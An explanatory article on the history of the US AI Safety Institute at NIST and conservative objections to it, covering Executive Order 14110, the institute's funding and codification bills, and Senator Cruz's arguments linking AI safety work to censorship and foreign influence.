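# Conservative objections to a federal AI safety institute in the United States

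## What was the US AI Safety Institute?

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a small federal office that tested advanced AI models and wrote guidance on making them safer. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency of the Commerce Department. In 2024 senators of both parties tried to make it permanent by law. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, and other conservatives opposed the effort, arguing that the institute carried out President Biden's executive order on AI, would lead to government control of speech, and would shield large AI companies from competition. The Trump administration kept the office but in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

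### NIST and the limits of its powers

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) put its staff at 3,400 and described a century of work on weights and measures, radio reception, DNA profiling and the collapse of the World Trade Center towers. NIST researchers were also working on AI long before chatbots became widely known, publishing on information retrieval in 1993 and measuring bias in facial recognition.

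NIST does not regulate. A federal agency can bind private companies only where Congress has given it that power by law, and Congress has given NIST no such power over AI developers. The Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* lists the agency's legal authorities, which deal with matters such as scientific reference data and a clearinghouse for technical information. A 1995 law also directs NIST to coordinate the government's work on technical standards with the private sector's. Even in that role, it has no control over other federal agencies, according to StandardsPortal's *U.S. Standards System*.

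NIST's AI publications are therefore voluntary guidance that no company is legally required to follow. The best-known example is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a general method for finding and reducing the harms an AI system might cause.

### What Executive Order 14110 ordered

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can direct how they use their existing powers but cannot give them new ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted more than 100 specific actions in the order for over 50 agencies.

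*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) assigned the technical work to NIST. Section 4.1 gave the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to issue guidelines for developing and deploying AI safely. It also called for benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Another requirement was a companion to the Risk Management Framework that would cover generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or video. NIST issued that companion in July 2024 as the Generative AI Profile, and Cruz was quoting from its list of risks within days.

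Reporting was the compulsory part, which Biden imposed under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their red-team tests. Until the Commerce Secretary set other criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

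Companies owed these reports to the federal government under rules set by the Commerce Secretary. NIST could not enforce those rules or issue its own, but other agencies could build its voluntary guidance into requirements. Companies had to report the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, so the guidance would have shaped what they reported. Biden also ordered agencies to incorporate the Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and then to take steps toward making all or part of those guidelines mandatory.

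Section 2(d) of the order also required AI policies to be consistent with the administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". It cited an earlier Biden order on racial equity and called for "rigorous regulation", among other measures, to keep AI from deepening discrimination. This language influenced how many Republicans read the rest of the order. In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal the order, which it accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology.

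### The institute in 2024

Press accounts differ on when and how AISI was created. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* attributed it to an executive order, while Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) dated its launch to February 2024. On November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it "will establish" the institute through NIST to support the department's duties under the order. In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly its first director. NIST's notice of the appointment, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, described the institute's founding as still to come in one sentence and as already done in another. The institute was thus announced in November 2023 and took shape as a working office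 over the following months. One conservative objection depends on how much it owed to the order.

AISI's three jobs, announced in November, were to help develop standards for testing AI models, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could try out models and study their risks. A strategy followed in May 2024. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* summarized the institute's goals as advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practice, and supporting other bodies working on the subject. The institute meant to tackle technical problems, including the lack of standard measures for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It also planned a network with its counterparts abroad, including the UK AI Safety Institute.

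Congress gave the institute only $10 million for fiscal year 2024. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the money was for testing experts, a joint research center and a consortium of outside members. Two Republicans, Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, were among the four senators who welcomed the funds. That amount pays for only dozens of specialists and their computing. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, an advocacy group's appeal, noted that Britain, the European Union, Canada and Singapore had all announced more funding for their institutes. The US budget has not grown since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the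 British budget.

The consortium made up some of the difference. By the order's first anniversary it had about 280 members, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). Members included Stanford University and Meta. The mix of companies and academics gave NIST expertise it could not have hired, but critics took this as evidence that the industry was helping to write its own rules.

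AISI needed access to AI models to test them. On August 29, 2024, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement "establishes the framework" for AISI to receive major new models before and after their public release. AISI and the companies would study how to evaluate the models' capabilities and risks, and AISI would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. By late October, AISI had completed its first test of a model before release. That month, Biden issued a national security memorandum that made AISI the center of the government's testing of advanced models.

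The memorandum enlarged the institute's role but gave it no new legal powers. AISI could not block a model's release or fine its developer, whatever the test results. It also could not compel companies to give it access to their models. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were memoranda of understanding, which Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described as not legally binding. AISI's successor has the same limits, and its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also refers to voluntary standards and voluntary agreements.

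### Why supporters wanted a law

Congress funded AISI but did not establish it by statute. An appropriation funds an office for a time but does not require it to continue. One Commerce Secretary had set up the institute by internal decision, so the next could close or redirect it in the same way. The Center for AI Policy gave this as its main reason for wanting Congress to act. *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, an early 2025 article from the Washington think tank Brookings, described the institute as existing only "on a temporary basis".

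Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which instructed his advisers to review every action that agencies had taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). In February, Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported that AISI's staff were bracing for dismissals. The institute survived, but no law required Trump to keep it.

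Codifying a body means giving it that legal basis. For example, a 2026 bill provides that the Commerce Secretary "shall establish" a center on AI within NIST no later than 60 days after enactment, and then lists the center's activities (House Science Committee, 2026). Once such a clause is law, a secretary cannot legally shut the center down unless Congress repeals the clause. But Congress can still cut the center's funding, and the administration still chooses its director.

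Codifying a program is also ordinary. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2020 Congress codified the American AI Initiative, a program from Trump's first term. Congress can also codify an advisory body without making it a regulator. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and led the 2024 bill, presented AISI's guidelines and tests as voluntary and intended them to stay voluntary.

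Cruz was the senior Republican on that committee, which oversees NIST, and became its chairman in January 2025. MeriTalk reported that when the committee voted on the bill in July 2024, he called AISI "radical" and said that White House political officials and members of big tech ran it. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, led by Jim Jordan of Ohio, came to the subject through an investigation into whether federal officials had pressed technology companies to restrict speech. Free-market policy groups worried instead about the large technology companies' support for the institute, which Winfree (2024) described as a warning sign in *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*, written for the Economic Policy Innovation Center. Some Republicans supported the bill. Young led it with Cantwell, and its other sponsors included the Republicans Marsha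 Blackburn of Tennessee and Roger Wicker of Mississippi.

### Timeline

- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- November 1, 2023: The Commerce Department announces that it will establish AISI within NIST.
- February 2024: Raimondo names Elizabeth Kelly as AISI's first director.
- April 18, 2024: Cantwell introduces the bill to codify the institute, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4178* (2024).
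- July 31, 2024: The Senate Commerce Committee approves the bill by voice vote. It does not become law.
- August 29, 2024: AISI announces its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- June 3, 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announces that AISI will become CAISI, with a primary role that FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged "more or less the same".
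- April 2026: The administration hires a new CAISI director and fires him within days. Chris Fall replaces him.
- Late May 2026: NIST renames the consortium and invites new members, as The National (2026) reported.
- June 25, 2026: The House Science Committee advances a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).
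- July 2026: Fall resigns after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, takes over as acting head, as Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported.
- Autumn 2026: The center becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) called it "recently renamed" on October 28. The federal government had by then adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, a change that Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, described.
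- November 8, 2026: The Associated Press reports that the center has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and has recently been reporting informally to an office of the White House.

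## Was the institute a product of Biden's executive order?

Conservatives tied AISI to Executive Order 14110 in two ways. Cruz's argument was political. Republicans had promised to undo the order, and a law codifying AISI would preserve part of it after they did. Winfree argued on legal grounds that Congress had neither created nor funded the institute. Either claim could be true without the other, because an office can take its agenda from a president and have a separate legal basis.

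### The political objection

Fortune (2024) reported that Trump signaled soon after Biden signed the order that he would do away with it if he returned to office. The Republican Party (2024) adopted the pledge in a two-sentence passage on AI in its platform of July 8, 2024. In place of the order, the party promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The passage does not mention AISI or NIST, and it was unclear what repealing the order would mean for the institute, which the Commerce Department had announced two days after Biden signed the order.

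Cruz linked the institute to Biden on July 31, when the Senate Commerce Committee took up Cantwell and Young's bill. According to MeriTalk, he said the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute" and builds on the "authorities and directions" that NIST had received from Biden. His prepared remarks for the session, published by the committee as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, described both Biden's executive actions and the committee's AI bills as steps toward European-style regulation. He had grouped them the same way earlier that month at a hearing on AI and privacy, according to the committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*.

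If the bill had passed in 2024, a Republican president could have revoked the order on his first day but would still have been legally required to run the institute until Congress repealed the law.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had a milder complaint. In R Street's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he objected that Biden had derailed bipartisan work in Congress by claiming "so much unilateral authority over AI policy". He argued that the White House should have gone to Congress first. In R Street's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he more sharply accused the administration of trying to make AI laws "by executive decree". Thierer was criticizing Biden's method, which a statute would partly fix. His argument gives no reason to vote against codifying AISI unless one also dislikes what the institute does, as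 Cruz did.

### What Biden ordered NIST to do

The text of the order in the Federal Register never names AISI, although Winfree wrote that the order "established" the institute, and MeriTalk, a trade publication with no stake in the dispute, reported the same. Biden did explicitly provide for other bodies in the order. Section 12 establishes a White House AI Council, and in section 4.3 he told the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, an advisory committee whose name could easily be confused with AISI's.

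What Biden did give NIST was a long list of tasks, mostly with deadlines:

- Section 4.1(a): the safety guidelines, benchmarks and red-teaming procedures, along with environments for testing.
- Section 4.4(b)(ii): work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, so that suppliers can spot dangerous sequences.
- Section 9(b): guidelines to help agencies judge differential privacy, a mathematical technique for limiting what published data can reveal about any one person.
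- Section 10.1(d)(i): tools to help agencies manage the risks of their own AI systems.
- Section 11(c)(i): help for the State Department and the US Agency for International Development with a handbook on AI in developing countries.

The Commerce Secretary also had to report on ways to label and detect AI-generated content, under section 4.5, and to lead work on AI standards with other countries, under section 11(b).

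AISI took on only part of this. The three jobs the Commerce Department announced for it in November 2023 (standards for testing models, standards for authenticating content, and places to test) correspond closely to sections 4.1 and 4.5. AISI's first major guidance, a July 2024 draft on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, responded to the requirement in section 4.1 for guidelines on such models. Other NIST staff handled much of the rest. For example, they published draft guidelines on differential privacy in December 2023, two months before AISI had a director.

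AISI's best-known work, testing companies' unreleased models, went beyond the tasks in the order. Biden told NIST to write guidelines so that developers could run red-team tests, and told the developers to report their results, but he did not tell NIST to test the models itself. AISI gained that opportunity through its voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The order is indirectly linked to the testing, because section 4.8 called for the national security memorandum in which Biden later made AISI the center of the government's testing. However, he issued that memorandum in October, after the agreements were in place.

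### What earlier law already allowed

NIST's authority over AI came from Congress, much of it from a law passed during Trump's first term. Cruz referred to "authorities" that Biden gave to NIST, but Biden had none to give. He acknowledged this in section 13 of his order, which left agencies' legal authority unchanged and made the whole order subject to existing law and available funds.

The NIST Act, the agency's basic statute, allows the agency to develop test methods, work with industry on voluntary standards and sign research agreements with companies. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and standards for detecting bias in training data and applications, and to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks. The act was part of a large defense bill that Congress passed on January 1, 2021, over a Trump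 veto unrelated to AI. NIST published the framework in January 2023, nine months before Biden's order.

Trump himself had given NIST work on AI. In Executive Order 13859 of February 2019, he told the agency to plan the federal government's role in developing standards for reliable and trustworthy AI systems. His Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 set rules for the government's own use of AI. Biden built on that order by requiring each agency to have a chief AI officer, who inherited duties from it, and by continuing Trump's practice of having agencies publish lists of their AI systems.

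Biden's order changed NIST's priorities and pace. The 2020 act doesn't specifically address generative AI, which was then a research subject, or models that might help someone build a biological weapon. The order named both, set deadlines, and tied NIST's red-teaming guidance to the companies' mandatory reports.

The bill's sponsors traced its origins to Congress. Cantwell, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, said that the bill built on recommendations of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which Congress had created in the 2020 act. Young argued that voluntary standards and partnerships among government, companies and universities would help the United States stay ahead in AI, and he did not mention Biden's order. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation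 Act of 2024* (2024) supports the sponsors' claim that the standards were voluntary, since the section on the institute falls under a title headed "Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Standards".

Still, Cruz had good grounds for linking the institute to the order politically. The Commerce Department had said that AISI would support the department's duties under the order. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, came from the White House, where she had helped shape the order. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, called AISI's first funding a "strong down payment" on carrying out the order, according to a summary of VentureBeat's reporting in Best of AI's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million* (2024). A Republican who had promised to repeal the order could reasonably conclude from Schumer's statement that funding AISI helped carry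 it out.

### Did Congress fund it?

Winfree, who had been director of budget policy in Trump's first White House, published his article in National Review in October 2024. He objected largely to how AISI was funded. He claimed that Congress had never appropriated funds for the institute, that AISI had "diverted" $10 million from a fund for modernizing government technology, and that it appeared to be benefiting from $337 million taken from a rural broadband program.

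Congress had funded AISI seven months earlier. In March 2024, Schumer announced in a release from Senate Democrats that the spending bill covering the Commerce Department included "up to $10 million" to establish the institute at NIST. Biden signed the package that month. The Insights Association, a trade group for market researchers, said the money was intended "specifically to stand up this new institute". Two Republicans, Young and Rounds, had joined two Democrats in writing to the Senate Appropriations Committee in support of the funding, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

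The form of the grant does not support Winfree's assertion that Congress "has never appropriated any funding" for AISI, though it does raise two technical points about how Congress provides money. The phrase "up to" sets a ceiling and guarantees nothing. Spending laws also tend to give an agency one large sum and leave the amounts for particular projects to an accompanying statement, such as the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Murray* (2024) for this package. Instructions in such a statement carry less legal force than the law itself.

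The $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund was separate from the $10 million in the spending package. The fund, run through the General Services Administration (GSA), pays for improvements to agencies' computer systems. GSA's July 19 release, *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), announced the award "to support the growth" of AISI. GSA argued that agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them, and that a central testing office would save the government billions of dollars.

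Whether this was a diversion depends on how broadly one reads the fund's purpose. The other award in the same announcement supports Winfree's view. The Energy Department received $3.8 million to rebuild a 15-year-old data system used in nuclear emergencies, the kind of upgrade he thought the fund was for. AISI was a new office with no old system to replace, and NIST's director said the money would "build the foundation" for it. The AISI award is also the funding with the clearest link to Biden's order. In section 10.1(g), Biden asked the fund's board to consider giving priority to AI projects for at least a year. But the fund's money came from Congress. By April 2024 it had received $225 million through annual budgets and $1 billion from the American Rescue Plan, a 2021 law, according to GSA (2024).

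Official records do not support the largest figure. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) is a $42.45 billion effort to extend high-speed internet, run by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Status Report on NTIA's Broadband Programs* (2024) recorded a 2024 transfer from BEAD's administrative budget to three other broadband programs, under authority in that year's spending law. About $810 million remained for administration. An earlier report from the same office put the administrative budget at up to $849 million, so the drop was about $39 million. BEAD's August 2024 spending plan closely matches this, with net outgoing transfers of $38.3 million for the year.

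Winfree's $337 million is almost nine times that amount. He did not explain how the money reached AISI, and the sum would have been unusually large for an office with a regular budget of $10 million. A transfer after August is possible, but neither the inspector general's report nor the spending plan shows any sign that one was being prepared.

He was more accurate in writing that BEAD had not yet connected a household. By late June 2024, NTIA had approved initial proposals from only 15 of the 56 states and territories, and they had drawn about $95 million in total. But the delay was in planning and approval, and tens of billions of dollars were still unspent. Cruz, by contrast, accused NTIA of hoarding nearly $1 billion in BEAD funds to build a "central planning bureaucracy" in a November 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024).

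Winfree's remaining claim that Congress did not create AISI is correct, but his inference that the institute was unlawful is weak. An agency can organize its staff into a new office to do work that Congress has already assigned to it, and NIST had such an assignment. Congress then funded the office by name. Without its own statute, AISI was easy to close, which was the sponsors' reason for proposing one. Winfree still wanted Congress to reject the bill, based on his separate argument that large technology companies had captured the institute.

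### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The White House AI Council had no other basis, and companies' duty to report on their largest models rested on Biden's instruction in the order to the Commerce Secretary. If the order had also created AISI, the institute would have needed new authority to continue.

Trump's order of January 23, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, directed agencies to "suspend, revise, or rescind" any actions under Biden's order that conflicted with the new administration's policy. Trump's officials thus had an instruction to look for actions that stemmed from Biden's order, and they had the power to close the institute because no statute protected it. In June, Lutnick renamed it instead. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the change as a turn toward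 national security and deregulation. The center continued to use NIST's existing powers and its own modest budget, although Congress had passed no law to establish it and Trump had issued no order to create it.

The office's survival without the order shows that the Trump administration did not think it needed the order as a legal basis. It does not prove that the office is lawful, since no court ruled on the question. Winfree's complaint about the missing statute applied to the renamed center as much as to AISI, and House Republicans were still trying to pass one in 2026.

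The political objection is harder to test in this way, because Cruz was predicting the effects of a bill that did not pass. Lutnick could change AISI's name and direction with an announcement because no law prevented it. Cruz was right that codification would have protected part of Biden's AI program from a revocation, but that part was an office for voluntary testing and guidance. The compulsory reporting would still have lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the order.

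## Why did Senator Cruz link AI safety to censorship?

Cruz argued that officials who set out to make AI safe would end up deciding what it could say. He made this argument most fully in a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) and dated November 21, 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. Cruz was asking whether a British nonprofit had broken the American law on foreign agents, and he used the argument about speech to explain why foreign influence on AI policy mattered.

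### The argument in the Garland letter

Cruz moved from the meaning of "safety" to the control of speech in four steps:

1. The "technocrats and academics" who warn about AI safety define the risks as disinformation, bias and harm to the environment.
2. They therefore want governments everywhere to adopt enforceable standards.
3. Such standards would empower "unelected bureaucrats" to oversee AI developers and their products.
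4. Officials would censor the code and AI-generated material they disfavored, and so gain control over what citizens can say and read.

An official who wants a claim removed from a social network has to persuade the company to take down users' posts. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer can change what it tells every user about a subject by altering its training or filters. In a September letter to the RAND Corporation, a research organization whose staff had helped draft Biden's order, Cruz had written that the administration wanted to determine "at the technology's outset" what Americans could see and share (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

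Cruz took his definition of safety from the interim international report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report covers bias and environmental harm, but it also covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI, which Cruz left out. He had better evidence in the RAND letter, where he showed that a senior member of the administration treated false information as a safety problem. He quoted Vice President Kamala Harris, who called misinformation and disinformation one of the greatest threats to democracy while speaking about AI's "existential threats" at the first global AI safety summit in November 2023.

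Cruz had less evidence on enforcement. He quoted Bengio's warning of "epidemics of automated fake news" but no proposal from Bengio for binding rules on content. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Bengio's report would make no policy or regulatory recommendations. Cruz's clearest example of a binding rule was the European Union's AI Act, whose drafters counted the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among AI's risks. The act shows that a government can cover content in binding AI law, but European lawmakers passed it, and NIST had no power to do anything similar.

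Cruz's American example was the Generative AI Profile. He quoted the Commerce Department's announcement of it, which mentioned "mis- and disinformation or hate speech and other harmful content". The Profile was voluntary guidance, and Cruz wrote that it "helps" developers reduce such risks, but he still called it one of the "censorship-enabling restrictions" that the administration was imposing. In the Senate Commerce Committee press release *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, he said the administration had "already imposed" them.

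In the RAND letter, Cruz came closest to describing a means of enforcement. Biden's order required developers to report their test results, which Cruz said would show officials how well a model "conforms with NIST's woke AI 'safety' standards". The order did not require models to pass the tests. Cruz also wrote that officials could monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model", but the reporting requirement covered only the very largest models and computing clusters.

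In the Garland letter, Cruz also wrote that people who exaggerate AI's dangers want to control "information flow" as well as the technology. He cited no statement to that effect by Bengio, an AISI official or anyone else, and instead inferred the motive from European regulation. He ended his account of American policy with a post by Elon Musk saying that politicians who want to stop misinformation really want to stop people from contradicting their lies.

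Cruz was opening his case with censorship by September, but it had been a smaller part of that case over the summer. On July 1 he wrote to Commerce Secretary Raimondo about outside organizations that were paying for AI staff in federal agencies. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he called "algorithmic discrimination" an alarmist phrase meant to justify "policing and potential censorship of AI algorithms", before returning to staffing. On July 31, when the committee approved the AISI bill, he mocked companies for applauding a new bureaucracy that would stop AI from "spreading disinformation, promoting bias, accelerating climate change" and annihilating the human race. His prepared remarks, also published by the committee, were mainly about the companies' influence.

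### The dispute over social media

Many Republicans believed that federal officials had already used jawboning against social media companies, and Cruz feared the same would happen with AI. Jawboning is informal government pressure on private companies to restrict speech that the government could not lawfully ban. Because jawboning works without legal orders, the voluntary status of AISI's guidance did little to reassure conservatives who had followed the dispute.

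The agency they mentioned most was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Congress voted unanimously in 2018 to create it to protect federal networks and critical infrastructure such as power grids. *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a September 2025 Senate Commerce Committee report by Cruz's staff, describes how CISA officials then met regularly with social media companies about alleged misinformation. It says they also practiced "switchboarding", passing on to the companies posts that others, such as local election officials, had flagged as false.

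Under Biden, a CISA team worked to counter misinformation from Americans as well as foreigners. It also dealt with "malinformation", which the agency defined as information that is "factual, but used out of context to mislead, harm, or manipulate", so officials could object to true statements.

COVID-19 widened the dispute. Platforms removed posts suggesting that the virus had escaped from a laboratory, an explanation that the FBI, the Energy Department and the CIA later favored. *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (May 2024), from Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, described a months-long White House campaign directed at Facebook, Google and Amazon. It reported that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies by the end of 2021 in ways that addressed the administration's criticism. In August 2024, Meta's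 chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the administration had pressed his company to censor COVID-19 content. Cruz sent the RAND letter less than three weeks later.

The contacts and the pressure are well documented, though the Supreme Court declined in June 2024 to decide whether they broke the law. Cruz blamed the Biden administration, subtitling the 2025 report "How the Biden Administration Converted" CISA into "the Thought Police", but the contacts over the 2020 election took place while Trump was president. Trump quarrelled with the agency that year for a different reason. As MeriTalk recalled, he fired its director, Chris Krebs, for saying that the election had been secure.

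The 2020 contacts support a version of Cruz's argument that does not depend on who is president. His staff wrote that "unelected bureaucrats have outsized power" whoever occupies the White House, and asked members of Congress to remember CISA when considering new AI agencies. CISA moved into judging speech despite having a narrow technical job and support from both parties, and AISI also had a narrow technical job and a bill with sponsors from both parties. Cruz later applied the principle to his own side, at least in words. When he announced a bill against jawboning in October 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Cruz Bill Takes Aim at Alleged Biden Censorship of Social Media* (2025) quoted him as saying that no official should engage in it "regardless of party".

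CISA's history is a reason to limit what an AI agency may ask of companies, but it is much weaker as evidence of what AISI was doing. People who investigated CISA had records of meetings and specific posts that officials had passed to companies. Cruz's letters on AI contain no message in which AISI's staff asked a developer to change or suppress a model's answer.

Cruz tried to link AI safety to censorship through the people involved, telling RAND that the groups shaping AI policy were "the very same ones" that had helped to censor social media. The Department of Homeland Security did hire RAND in 2021 and 2022 to study misinformation, and in 2022 it asked for a research agenda to support programs against misinformation. These contracts do not show that RAND had any posts removed.

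A RAND paper from April 2024 was better evidence for Cruz's claim. In it, Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra recommended that the government consider setting "requirements for basic content moderation regimes" for AI platforms, and suggested rules on training data or filters on a model's inputs and outputs. They were proposing compulsory controls on AI content, and RAND had worked on Biden's order. However, they wrote the paper as advice to lawmakers six months after Biden signed the order, and neither he nor NIST had adopted the proposal.

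Federal research grants gave Republicans a more direct link between AI and the social media dispute. In February 2024 the House Judiciary Committee accused the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, of paying for AI tools that governments and large companies could use to restrict some viewpoints and promote others. Cruz's staff had counted more than 100 grants, worth over $66 million, for misinformation research between 2021 and 2023. One gave $5 million to the University of Wisconsin for a "digital dashboard" to help officials spot and correct misinformation. AISI had no part in these grants.

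On December 18, 2024, four weeks after the Garland letter, House Judiciary Republicans published *The Federal Government's Attempt to Control Artificial Intelligence to Suppress Free Speech*, a report whose title makes the same charge Cruz did. Like him, they looked to Britain for evidence. They quoted the UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, which included bias and misinformation among the risks the institute would explore.

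The following year, after the committee had published its conclusion, its chairman, Jim Jordan, sought direct evidence. According to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, he asked 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, for all their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content. He wanted to know "how and to what extent" officials had coerced or colluded with them.

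In September 2025, Cruz's staff cited the House report when they wrote that NIST had "begun to establish a censorship apparatus for AI". They relied on the Generative AI Profile, NIST's testing programs, and the definition of red-teaming in Biden's order. That definition partly supports them. Red-teaming in computer security has usually meant searching for technical weaknesses, and the order extended it to "harmful or discriminatory outputs". But they also wrote that companies were "required" to undergo testing, citing AISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which were voluntary. Elsewhere in their report they were more cautious, writing that the administration "stopped short" of carrying out its full plans for AI at the Department of Homeland Security and that a censorship regime "may have been only a matter of time".

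### The charge of foreign influence

Europe was a large part of Cruz's argument in the Garland letter. He wrote that if the "radical left" brought European AI policy to the United States, European censorship would come with it. He pointed to three kinds of contact: an agreement on testing, two meetings in San Francisco, and lobbying by a British research group.

Raimondo and her British counterpart, Michelle Donelan, signed the testing agreement on April 1, 2024. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* described a plan for the two countries' institutes to develop tests for the most advanced models, share information and exchange staff. Cruz complained that Congress had given no explicit direction for this and had not received the text. That was a fair point about oversight, but the agreement was not secret. The UK government published a summary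 of its main points, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the day after the signing.

The meetings took place in the week Cruz wrote. On November 20 and 21, the US government hosted the first gathering of a network of AI safety institutes from nine countries and the European Union. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the subjects were model testing, risk assessment and the risks of AI-generated content. The last of these comes closest to Cruz's concern about speech. On November 21 and 22, the UK AI Safety Institute held a second event, organized with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research group based in Britain.

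Cruz told Garland that this second event would discuss "the design and implementation of a new global regulatory framework". But the organizers had invited about 100 people to discuss "the design and implementation of frontier AI safety frameworks", according to the UK AI Safety Institute's page *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*. These frameworks are companies' own plans for handling dangerous capabilities in their models. Leading developers had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to write them. The UK government said in response to a freedom-of-information request that the event was mainly for the companies that had made this promise. AISI also took part. Governments could later copy such plans into law, but the conference had no power to regulate anyone.

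The legal charge against the Centre involved the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires anyone who does political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department and disclose the work and the payment for it. Registered agents may continue the work. The act covers those who act at a foreign principal's request or under its control, and those whose activities the principal directs or largely finances.

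Cruz showed that the Centre was active in American policy. It had answered federal requests for comment, spoken at a Senate forum on AI and lobbied officials in Washington. It belonged to AISI's consortium, and NIST cited it several times in the draft guidance on misuse of AI models. The Centre's own *Annual Report 2024* described its research as "directly informing policymaking processes across the UK, Europe, and the US" and mentioned its collaboration with the British institute.

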